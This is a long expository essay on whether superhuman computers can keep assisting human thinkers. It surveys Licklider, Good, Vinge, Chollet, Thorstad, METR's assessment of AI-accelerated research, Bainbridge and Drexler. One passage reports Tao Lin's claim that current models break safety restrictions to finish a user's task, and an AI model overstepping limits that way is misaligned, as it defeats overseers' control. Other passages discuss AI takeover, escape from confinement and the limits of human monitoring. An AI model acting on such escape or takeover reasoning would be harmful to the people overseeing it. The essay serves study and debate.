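# Whether Superhuman Computers Could Assist Human Mental Work

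## What it means for a computer to exceed the human mind and still assist it

Since the early decades of electronic computing, scientists and futurists have predicted machines whose mental capacity exceeds that of people. Many also expected such machines to help people think. A doctor, a judge or a town planner would hand over part of the work and reach better answers than before. These expectations seem to conflict, since it is unclear how a computer could exceed the planner's mind and still leave the planner something to contribute. Some of the conflict is real, and some arises because people use "superhuman" and "assist" to mean quite different things.

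### Three ways of being ahead

Someone who claims that computers exceed human levels may be talking about raw capacity, about results on particular tasks, or about general ability.

Raw capacity is the number of operations a machine or brain carries out per second. For computers, it is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, "given the right software", which he said might be very hard to create. The Fugaku supercomputer already ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s when he wrote, some 400 times his figure. It still couldn't do a lawyer's work because nobody had the software for it, so a lead in raw capacity does not determine how useful a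 computer is.

Results on particular tasks are easier to compare, since a person and a machine can attempt the same thing. A machine is narrowly superhuman if it does better than the best people at one kind of task. A pocket calculator qualifies, because nobody multiplies eight-digit numbers as quickly and reliably. So does the chess program Stockfish, which no human player can match, though it can do nothing outside chess. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, uses percentiles of the adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" starts at the 50th, "Expert" at the 90th, and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. It places Stockfish in the top grade. It puts calculator software at the bottom, under "No AI", because its table sorts kinds of artificial intelligence, but judged only by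 who gets the better answer, the calculator belongs with Stockfish.

The difficulty begins with general ability. A machine is broadly superhuman if it is as good as or better than the best human experts in almost every field of mental work, and the narrow examples all fall far short of this. Such a machine need not beat the top specialist in any field. If it could read a biopsy as well as the best oncologist, a statute as well as the best tax lawyer, and so on across almost every field, it would still exceed every human being, because no one person has all of those specialists' skills.

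Other writers set different thresholds, some of them extreme, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is superhuman. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that an all-round expert would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they reserve the term for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

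There is also no agreed way to add up abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to general ability or very far from it, depending on what remains in the last 20 percent. Morris and colleagues decline to name a pass mark for a similar reason. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to their division of systems into "narrow" and "general" on the grounds that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five of them. The objection seems right, so narrowly and broadly superhuman are best read as the two ends of a range, with current AI systems somewhere in between.

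In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. For each faculty, they would report the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms, rather than combining the results into a single total. A system could score above 99 percent of people on memory and below half of them on learning. This profile is more useful than a total for judging whether a person can still contribute, because the low scores indicate where a person might help.

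### Faster, or better in kind

A computer could also exceed the human mind in two different ways, which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He called one "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind of roughly human quality that runs faster. To illustrate it, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would last the prisoner about 2,700 years, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

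"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a higher clock speed. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast. At a million times normal speed, it would live a thousand years in under nine hours, but he doubted that those years would add up to any human insight. He admitted that it was hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. This is a weakness in the idea, though perhaps an unavoidable one, because thoughts that a person could describe in detail would not be beyond human reach.

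The philosopher Nick Bostrom later distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. The collective kind does best on work that can be divided into parts. It may also be the easiest to create because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a digital system can be copied exactly, including its memory.

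Whether a computer is merely faster than the human mind or better in kind matters for assistance mostly because it affects whether people can check the computer's work. Given enough years, a person could in principle follow every step a merely faster computer takes, so the computer saves time. If the computer is better in kind, some steps may stay unclear however long the person studies them, and the person then has to judge the work by its results or take it on trust. A large enough difference in speed has nearly the same effect, since no one lives long enough to spend three centuries checking a line of reasoning.

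### Who assists whom

A person and a machine can divide mental work in three basic ways. The machine can assist the person, who sets the task and keeps control of it. The machine can lead while the person assists by guiding it, correcting it or doing some of the smaller jobs. The machine can also work alone.

Morris and colleagues use a finer scale to describe AI's role. AI is a "tool" when someone uses a search engine or a grammar checker, and a "consultant" when it takes on a substantial task on request, such as summarising documents. As a "collaborator" it shares goals and tasks with the person on equal terms. As an "expert" it leads the work, while the person gives feedback or performs subtasks. Their example is the use of AI to advance scientific discovery, as in protein folding. As an "agent" it is fully autonomous. The tool and the consultant assist the person, the collaborator and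 the person assist each other, and the person assists the expert.

Morris and colleagues argue that greater ability on this scale makes new arrangements possible without forcing anyone to adopt them. Even if excellent self-driving technology were on sale, for example, a learner would need to practise without it, and some people would go on driving because they like to. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, and argues that it is the combination of all three at a high level that would let machines replace people wholesale. By that reasoning, if the all-round expert acted only when asked, it would remain an assistant however intelligent it was. Much would still depend on whether companies and governments were content to keep it as one.

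### Beating the person and losing to the machine

"Assist" is also ambiguous. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone distinguished its two meanings in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the same person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone.

Suppose a radiologist and a program each read the same 100 scans. Alone, the radiologist gets 70 right and the program gets 90. The radiologist then sees the program's answers and overrules 20 of them, correcting 7 wrong answers and replacing 13 right answers with wrong ones. Their combined score is 90 + 7 − 13 = 84. She reads 14 more scans correctly with the program than without it, which is a large augmentation, but the hospital would have had 6 more correct readings if she had left the program's answers alone.

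To reach synergy, she must rescue more answers than she spoils. If she rescued 7 and spoiled 5, the team would score 92, beating both her and the machine alone. If she accepted every answer without thinking, she would score 90, so the augmentation would grow to 20 scans but the synergy would be zero. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved in such a case, other than for ethical or legal reasons, if always following the machine is enough to improve the result.

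Researchers often cannot distinguish augmentation from synergy because they did not measure the machine by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, but only 171 included a score for the AI alone. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but in those 171 comparisons the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. A headline that doctors do better with a new program is therefore good evidence of augmentation but no evidence of synergy.

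The word "alone" is hard to apply because people have long used tools for demanding mental work, and those tools keep improving. Vinge guessed in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He called this route "Intelligence Amplification" because it raises what people can do mentally, whereas AI research tries to build a machine that thinks by itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that people allowed to use any tool could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. They therefore limit their comparison group of experts to the technology of 2010.

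The same paper considers a stricter test, which it calls "human obsolescence". A machine passes if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. In the radiology example, this would mean that nobody's corrections raise the score any longer. The paper does not adopt this test as its definition, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people are no longer needed. Even when people can add no thinking of their own, the paper argues, they would still have to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile. This argument depends on the assumption that choosing what is worthwhile is not itself a kind of thinking the machine could do better.

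### The mental roles at issue

"Mental work" covers several jobs, and a machine may be far ahead in one and absent from another. Take a health ministry that has to decide whether to pay for a new vaccine. Somebody, or something, has to fill each of these roles:

- setting goals: whether the ministry most wants fewer deaths, fewer missed school days or a smaller bill
- framing questions: turning the goal into something answerable, such as whether one dose protects infants for two winters
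- recalling: what earlier trials found, and where
- calculating: how many cases each million spent would prevent
- judging: whether a trial in one country tells the ministry much about another, or which of two conflicting results deserves more weight
- checking: finding the slip in the spreadsheet or the misread trial report
- deciding: saying yes or no while some of the evidence is still missing
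- answering for the result: facing parliament, a court or the families if the vaccine does harm.

Computers took over calculation long ago. In science, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), machines are now superhuman at searching huge quantities of information, at formal deduction when connected to proof software, and at running simulations repeatedly. People are still better at choosing questions that are important rather than merely tractable, and at moral responsibility. King has spent decades building robot scientists and wants to automate the whole scientific process, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate human abilities.

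The last role on the list, answering for a result, differs from the others because it depends on whom other people will hold to account. A machine could score at the top of every test without changing that. None of the ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues corresponds to this role, and it is hard to see how one could.

In late 2026, AI systems are superhuman at a growing number of individual tasks, but people disagree about how broad their abilities have become. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer and not a neutral party, said in November that the remaining gaps were no longer in intelligence but in specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

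There are three main views of what comes next. Some people expect computers to help human thinkers for a time and then outgrow them. Others expect a lasting partnership of the kind that the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider called "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. A third group denies that computers will surpass people in the ways that matter. The three groups disagree about whether hardware has caught up with the brain, how far to trust forecasts given how earlier ones turned out, whether a person adds anything when working with a more accurate machine, whether anyone would keep paying for human thought, and which of the eight roles people would keep.

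## The view that computers will assist people for a time and then outgrow them

People who hold this view agree that computers help people think, and many expect that help to become far more valuable. But they also expect it to end, because at some point the machines would do better without a human partner or would stop taking instructions from one. J. C. R. Licklider proposed an early version of this view, although he is best known for recommending a partnership between people and computers.

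### Licklider's interim

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, because he had found no time-and-motion study of scientific or technical thinking. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reported that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took him several hours of calculation to make the results comparable, and then a few seconds to see what they meant. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he often chose problems according to how much clerical labour they would take.

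He had recorded only his own work, and he knew this was weak evidence. He hoped his case wasn't typical but feared it was. His enthusiasm is still understandable, because if a computer took over the whole 85 percent, he could do nearly seven times as much actual thinking in the same working hours.

Licklider divided the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events, for which the computer might have no routine. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. It would also play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where his example was the fig tree, which depends on an insect for pollination, and the insect, which depends on the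 tree for food. He would not use the word for systems in which people only do the jobs that engineers failed to automate, because in those systems the people are helping the machine.

People who expect a lasting partnership still use Licklider's term "symbiosis", but he did not promise that the partnership would last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most functions then considered exclusively human. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He was interested in the time before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", and he expected those years to be the most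 intellectually creative in history.

Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", but he did not say who would set them later.

Computers already do some of the work that Licklider reserved for people. He expected people to be the ones who remembered that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947, and roughly which journal had printed it. People now leave that to search engines. Licklider gave people the tasks that the computers of 1960 could not do, and those who expect machines to outgrow people think machines will take over the remaining tasks too. Their success with some tasks is weak evidence that they will take over all of them, so the view also needs an argument for why progress would continue past the human level.

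### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied one in 1965. Vinge quotes the central passage, which comes to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
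4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn, and the improvements would not shrink or slow down so much that the series petered out.
5. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.

The conclusion is that an intelligence explosion will leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people will ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

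The third step is sounder than it may look, because people would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and anything better than people at design should be able to improve on their work. Premise 5 is a forecast, and Good thought it more likely than not to come true before 2000.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which Good never states. He goes straight from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, then after 50 rounds the latest machine is about 117 times as good as the first. If the gains instead halve each time (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), every machine still designs a better one, as the third step requires, but none is ever as much as 22 percent better than the first.

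The argument also works with a weaker assumption than Good's. A machine that was superhuman only at AI research would be enough to begin the series, even if it could not read a biopsy or draft a will. This is why much of the present debate concerns how much of AI researchers' work AI systems can do.

The machine's docility determines what people get out of the explosion, but not whether it happens. A docile machine could go on assisting people indefinitely, but this would be augmentation without synergy, since they would add nothing to its answers. Good's argument therefore implies that people will stop contributing, but that the machine will stop assisting them only if it is not docile.

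### Why the machine might not stay a tool

Vinge thought that Good had captured the idea of a runaway growth in machine intelligence but avoided its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The comparison is weak because rabbits did not design people, whereas engineers choose at least some of what a machine is built to do. Vinge himself granted that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions. His argument from competition is harder to answer. He considered building rules into the machine's mind, but replied that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them. Companies and armies that wanted to win would then prefer the unrestricted version. By the same argument, a general ban would fail, because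 each advance in automation gives such a large advantage that whoever obeyed the ban would lose to someone who ignored it. On this account, one laboratory might satisfy Good's proviso, but the proviso might still fail in the wider world. Much depends on how far the rules would reduce the machine's ability, which Vinge did not estimate.

Turing had reached a similar conclusion without assuming an intelligence explosion. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, so they could keep everything they learned, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as the inhabitants of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* feared when they destroyed their machines.

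The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed this prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture but not its genes. People would benefit from the machines' labour for a time. Then, like grown children, the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes while their elderly parents faded away. Moravec saw this as a succession in which humanity could take pride. Whether others should feel the same is a question of values, separate from whether his forecast is right.

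### Lin's order of events

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a recent version of this view. He helps to block requests for assistance with weapons or hacking. In an interview published in November 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, he personally forecast that broadly superhuman AI would arrive around the end of 2027.

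Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes Lin at length on what would happen to workers. In his account, everyone loses their current job, moves briefly to a different occupation, and some time later becomes completely unemployable, dependent on the state with no hope of finding work again. Lin considers it very likely that this will happen to nearly everyone on Earth.

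Lin expects "a large gap" between the point at which AI could replace people in every role and the point at which it does because, he says, there are not enough robots. Companies would first have to develop better ones and then, as The Free Press Journal reports, manufacture billions of them. Lin said no when asked whether all of this could happen within 15 months, according to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable"*, described the prediction as a matter of "mere months", which does not distinguish Lin's date for the technology from his much vaguer date for its effects.

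The shortage of robots protects plumbers from replacement more than it protects town planners, whose reports, forecasts and letters don't require a robot arm. If Lin is right about the technology, mental work will therefore lose this protection before manual work does. Other things, such as law, habit and the wish to have someone to blame, could still slow the replacement of mental work, but the obstacle Lin points to is the shortage of robots.

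Lin also put the chance that AI eventually removes humanity from the equation at perhaps 20 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover at less than 50 percent. He did not think outright extinction especially likely. In the undramatic loss of control he sketched, people delegate more and more, understand less and less of what is going on, and end up like the contented passengers in the film *WALL-E*. Computers are still assisting people in this scenario when they begin to replace them. Each act of delegation is useful to the person who makes it, but together these acts leave nobody able to supervise the result.

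Lin's comments about current models bear on Good's proviso. He told Palisade that many AI systems break safety restrictions when doing so helps them finish a user's task, even if the user wants the restrictions to come first. Infobae reports that he included two of his employer's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. He believes the problem can be solved in principle, but that developers will probably miss the solution because they are in too much of a hurry.

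Readers have reason to be cautious about an insider's forecast. Wilkins points out that the interview appeared days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that its employees receive part of their pay in shares, and that frightening predictions can make a product look powerful. This gives Lin a motive to exaggerate, but he also used the interview to ask AI companies to cut their research to about a quarter of its present pace, a request unlikely to help the share price. A greater weakness is that his forecast is a personal estimate of something nobody has observed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* notes that research has yet to establish widespread job losses from AI, though such losses would not be expected before the sequence starts.

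### Objections to the explosion

According to Infobae, Lin expects that in about a year people will be able to leave an AI system to keep creating more intelligent ones on its own. That would test Good's fourth premise, which critics have disputed for years.

The AI researcher François Chollet made two arguments against this view in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The first is that only a small part of anyone's ability to solve problems comes from the brain, and the rest comes from language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built up, so a better brain would not get far by itself. Chollet adds that no single person has designed a mind cleverer than their own, and that if such a machine ever exists, a civilisation will have built it. The second argument is that science already improves itself, because scientists invent instruments and computers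 that make later scientists more productive. The number of scientists has also grown enormously, yet in Chollet's judgement discovery has advanced at a roughly steady rate, because the problems get harder and larger communities are harder to coordinate.

The first argument has become less convincing over time, because developers now train AI systems on a large part of what civilisation has written down, and a company can run many copies of one system together as something like a research community. Neither fact weakens the second argument, which does not depend on what a single mind can do.

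The philosopher David Thorstad developed this objection further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires very fast growth to continue through many rounds of improvement, and he finds the evidence for this strong claim too weak. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Thorstad cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks can also limit growth, because if one stage of the work cannot go faster, speeding up the others soon stops helping. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers achieve, such as their strength at chess.

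These points refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but they do not show that one is impossible. The chip industry did increase its number of researchers 18-fold, and chips kept improving. If the researchers were programs, each improvement in AI would also enlarge or strengthen the research force working on the next one. The outcome would then depend on whether the research effort grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

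Even if Chollet and Thorstad are right, part of the view still holds. Licklider conceded that the partnership would eventually end without mentioning an intelligence explosion, and Lin's sequence for workers requires only that machines match the best experts, at whatever pace. Slow progress would prolong the partnership, perhaps towards the upper end of Licklider's "10 or 500" years, but would not make it permanent.

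### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn the dispute into a question that measurements could in principle settle. They quote Good's claim and reply that an intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something blocks the feedback. They ask what would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute (the computing power used to train models).

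The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If developers can train a system to the same standard with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. By one measure, *A* rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The rate at which researchers add improvements is written *Ȧ*. The growth of *A* depends on how much *Ȧ* rises when *A* rises by 1 percent. If *Ȧ* rises by less than 1 percent, growth in *A* gradually slows. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the response has been well below 1 percent, which expresses Thorstad's point about ideas in numerical form.

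AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and these help researchers find better algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of its two links. Acceleration then sustains itself if

(direct effect of *A* on *Ȧ*) + (effect of *A* on capability × effect of capability on *Ȧ*) > 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.5, that a 1 percent gain in algorithms raises capability by 0.5 percent, and that a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the search for new algorithms by 0.8 percent. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Because the total is below 1, progress slows unless someone adds more researchers or computers. If AI systems became more useful in research, so that the 0.8 rose to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would sustain itself, even if the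 machines did not change dramatically as the total passed 1.

The economists measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that the condition holds if a one-point rise on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the feedback loops are not yet strong enough. They call the calculation rough and stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out that it will reach 15 percent in the near future.

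A crossing need not be permanent, since the strength of each link can change. Human judgement might come to limit the pace of research if AI systems lacked "taste" in choosing what to try. Shortages of computing power for experiments, good data, electricity or capital might also limit it. The acceleration could also be narrow. A system might improve rapidly at AI research but little at medicine, law or town planning, and so outgrow only AI researchers.

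Seven weeks after that paper, METR, the non-profit where Cunningham works, published an outside look at Anthropic's research, for which its staff had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and employees. They found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but considered that number very uncertain.

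This is the best public evidence that the loop is having a real effect, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

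A doubled pace does not show that Good's fourth premise holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a bolder inference, that if the acceleration compounds, as Good's premise requires, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also works at METR, but she was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted report.

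One discrepancy in METR's findings fits Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR treated the self-reports as very weak evidence, and they may be inflated. But if they are even half right, something other than the speed of individual researchers is limiting how fast the models improve. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

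Anthropic's researchers currently use its models mainly as assistants. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even an AI system that matched human researchers at the same cost would not necessarily replace them all, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in the laboratory after they were no longer needed.

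## The view that people and computers will remain partners

Licklider recommended a partnership between people and computers but conceded that it would end. Those who expect it to last have to explain what a person could still contribute alongside a machine that is better at most mental work. Some would give people and computers the jobs each does best. Others would keep superhuman ability in separate services that people direct, and a few would connect the human brain to the computer.

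### Dividing the work

In 1950, ten psychologists began planning research for the future of American air-traffic control. They had to consider which jobs should go to people and which to machines, and they had few rules to go by. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up a list of what each did better at the time:

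| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, which draws general principles from many cases | Doing many things at once |
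| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after seeing their instruments. An autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

The human column is now out of date. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning now extracts general patterns from masses of data. Paul Fitts and his colleagues had allowed for such changes by comparing people only with "present-day machines". In 1962 Fitts went further, writing that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it at least as well, so the lack of such a machine shows only that psychologists don't yet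 understand the function. By that reasoning, research could eventually remove any entry from the human column, but a lasting division of labour based on performance needs at least one entry to remain.

In their 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues also argued against having people supervise the machine, the job most often proposed for them to keep. Long stretches of watching make people bored and inattentive, and someone who hasn't been following the traffic cannot suddenly take charge of it. They recommended the reverse, with people doing the active work and machines stopping them from breaking basic safety rules, for example by putting two aircraft in the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly this way. Staff kept the trains moving, while automatic equipment did most of the work of preventing collisions.

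A fixed list also leaves out the possibility that the right tools could change what people are good at. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from that possibility in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He noted that people have limited senses and movements and think in small steps, but manage complicated things anyway because their culture supplies what he called "augmentation means": artefacts, language, methods of working, and training.

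Engelbart proposed treating the trained person and all of these aids as one system, since improving one part tends to lead to improvements in others. A better screen might make a new notation practical, and the notation might allow a new way of planning. He recommended beginning with tools for computer programmers, because the gains would help with the next round of research. He doubted that intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness, and saw no reason why that effectiveness should eventually improve less than travel had since the days of the horse and the sailing boat.

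As an example, he described an architect working at a screen about three feet across, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect makes all the design decisions, and the clerk shows him their consequences. When he specifies a floor and some walls, the clerk redraws the building on its hillside. It calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also simulates the future occupants' day to find where they will get in one another's way.

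This is augmentation in the sense used earlier, and probably synergy too, since the clerk doesn't propose designs. A modern AI system can both propose a design and calculate the glare. Once its proposals are better than the architect's, he is in the same position as the radiologist who overrules a more accurate program.

Even when people keep part of the work, automation can make them worse at it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial plants and drew examples from aircraft flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave the operators the tasks the designers can't think how to automate. Operators typically have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

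Taking over is hard because the operator has had so little practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, but after years of watching a screen the same person may overcorrect and make the plant swing back and forth around the target. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to form one, but an emergency rarely allows that. Emergencies also tend to call for unusual actions, which take more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on supervisors who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills.

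Watching is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the person watching, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never gets tired. A plant installs a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve decisions it wasn't good enough to make.

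Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. The computer could also make decisions using methods and at a speed that people can follow, although this may reduce the performance that justified installing it. The plants that fail least often may need to spend the most on training. Even so, she expected that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without them. Public demand for human operators would not make those operators useful, however.

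Her objection depends on the machine sometimes failing in ways that a practised person could correct, as present AI systems do. A broadly superhuman machine might fail in these ways so rarely that people would almost never need the training.

### Superhuman services under human direction

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, assumes that AI will eventually be able to automate every human task, so his view does not depend on there being things that only people can do. He expects this ability to come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that perform particular tasks and together cover almost everything people want done. One of these services would be the development of new services. The collection would have general intelligence, but no single system in it would need to be an independent agent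 with plans of its own.

Drexler gives the example of translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still end once it had turned one text into another. If developers trained it to translate well without wasting computing power, it would use its knowledge only for translating and would gain nothing by making plans for the world. He infers that a system can be extremely knowledgeable and capable without pursuing any goal beyond its current task.

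Drexler applies the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion. If separate tools take over AI research piece by piece, AI could improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself. He thinks a self-rewriting agent would be harder to build than the services and would offer customers little that the services did not. He does not rule out agents. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), he said that in his picture agents, such as self-driving cars, "are not central, they are products".

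People would direct the whole arrangement. Drexler accepts that some situations, such as a cyberattack, may require responses faster than any person can give. But he thinks people could take their time over strategy, choosing among several excellent options prepared by the machines. He also does not think human guidance would slow product development, since customers have to say what they want before anyone can supply it.

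By 1993, Drexler was already defending a version of this idea. He argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely, and Vinge replied with his story of the prisoner with very slow masters. The story assumes that the prisoner wants to escape, but in 2019 Drexler denied that a capable system must want to.

Competition is a more serious problem for Drexler. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a system that waits for a person to approve each step will lose to one that acts without waiting. He added that a system free to choose its own data and experiments will learn faster. Moreover, some buyers want money rather than a specific product such as a translation or a bridge design. A system that could earn money with almost no supervision would be worth a great deal to its owner, even if a set of directed services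 could do all the same productive work.

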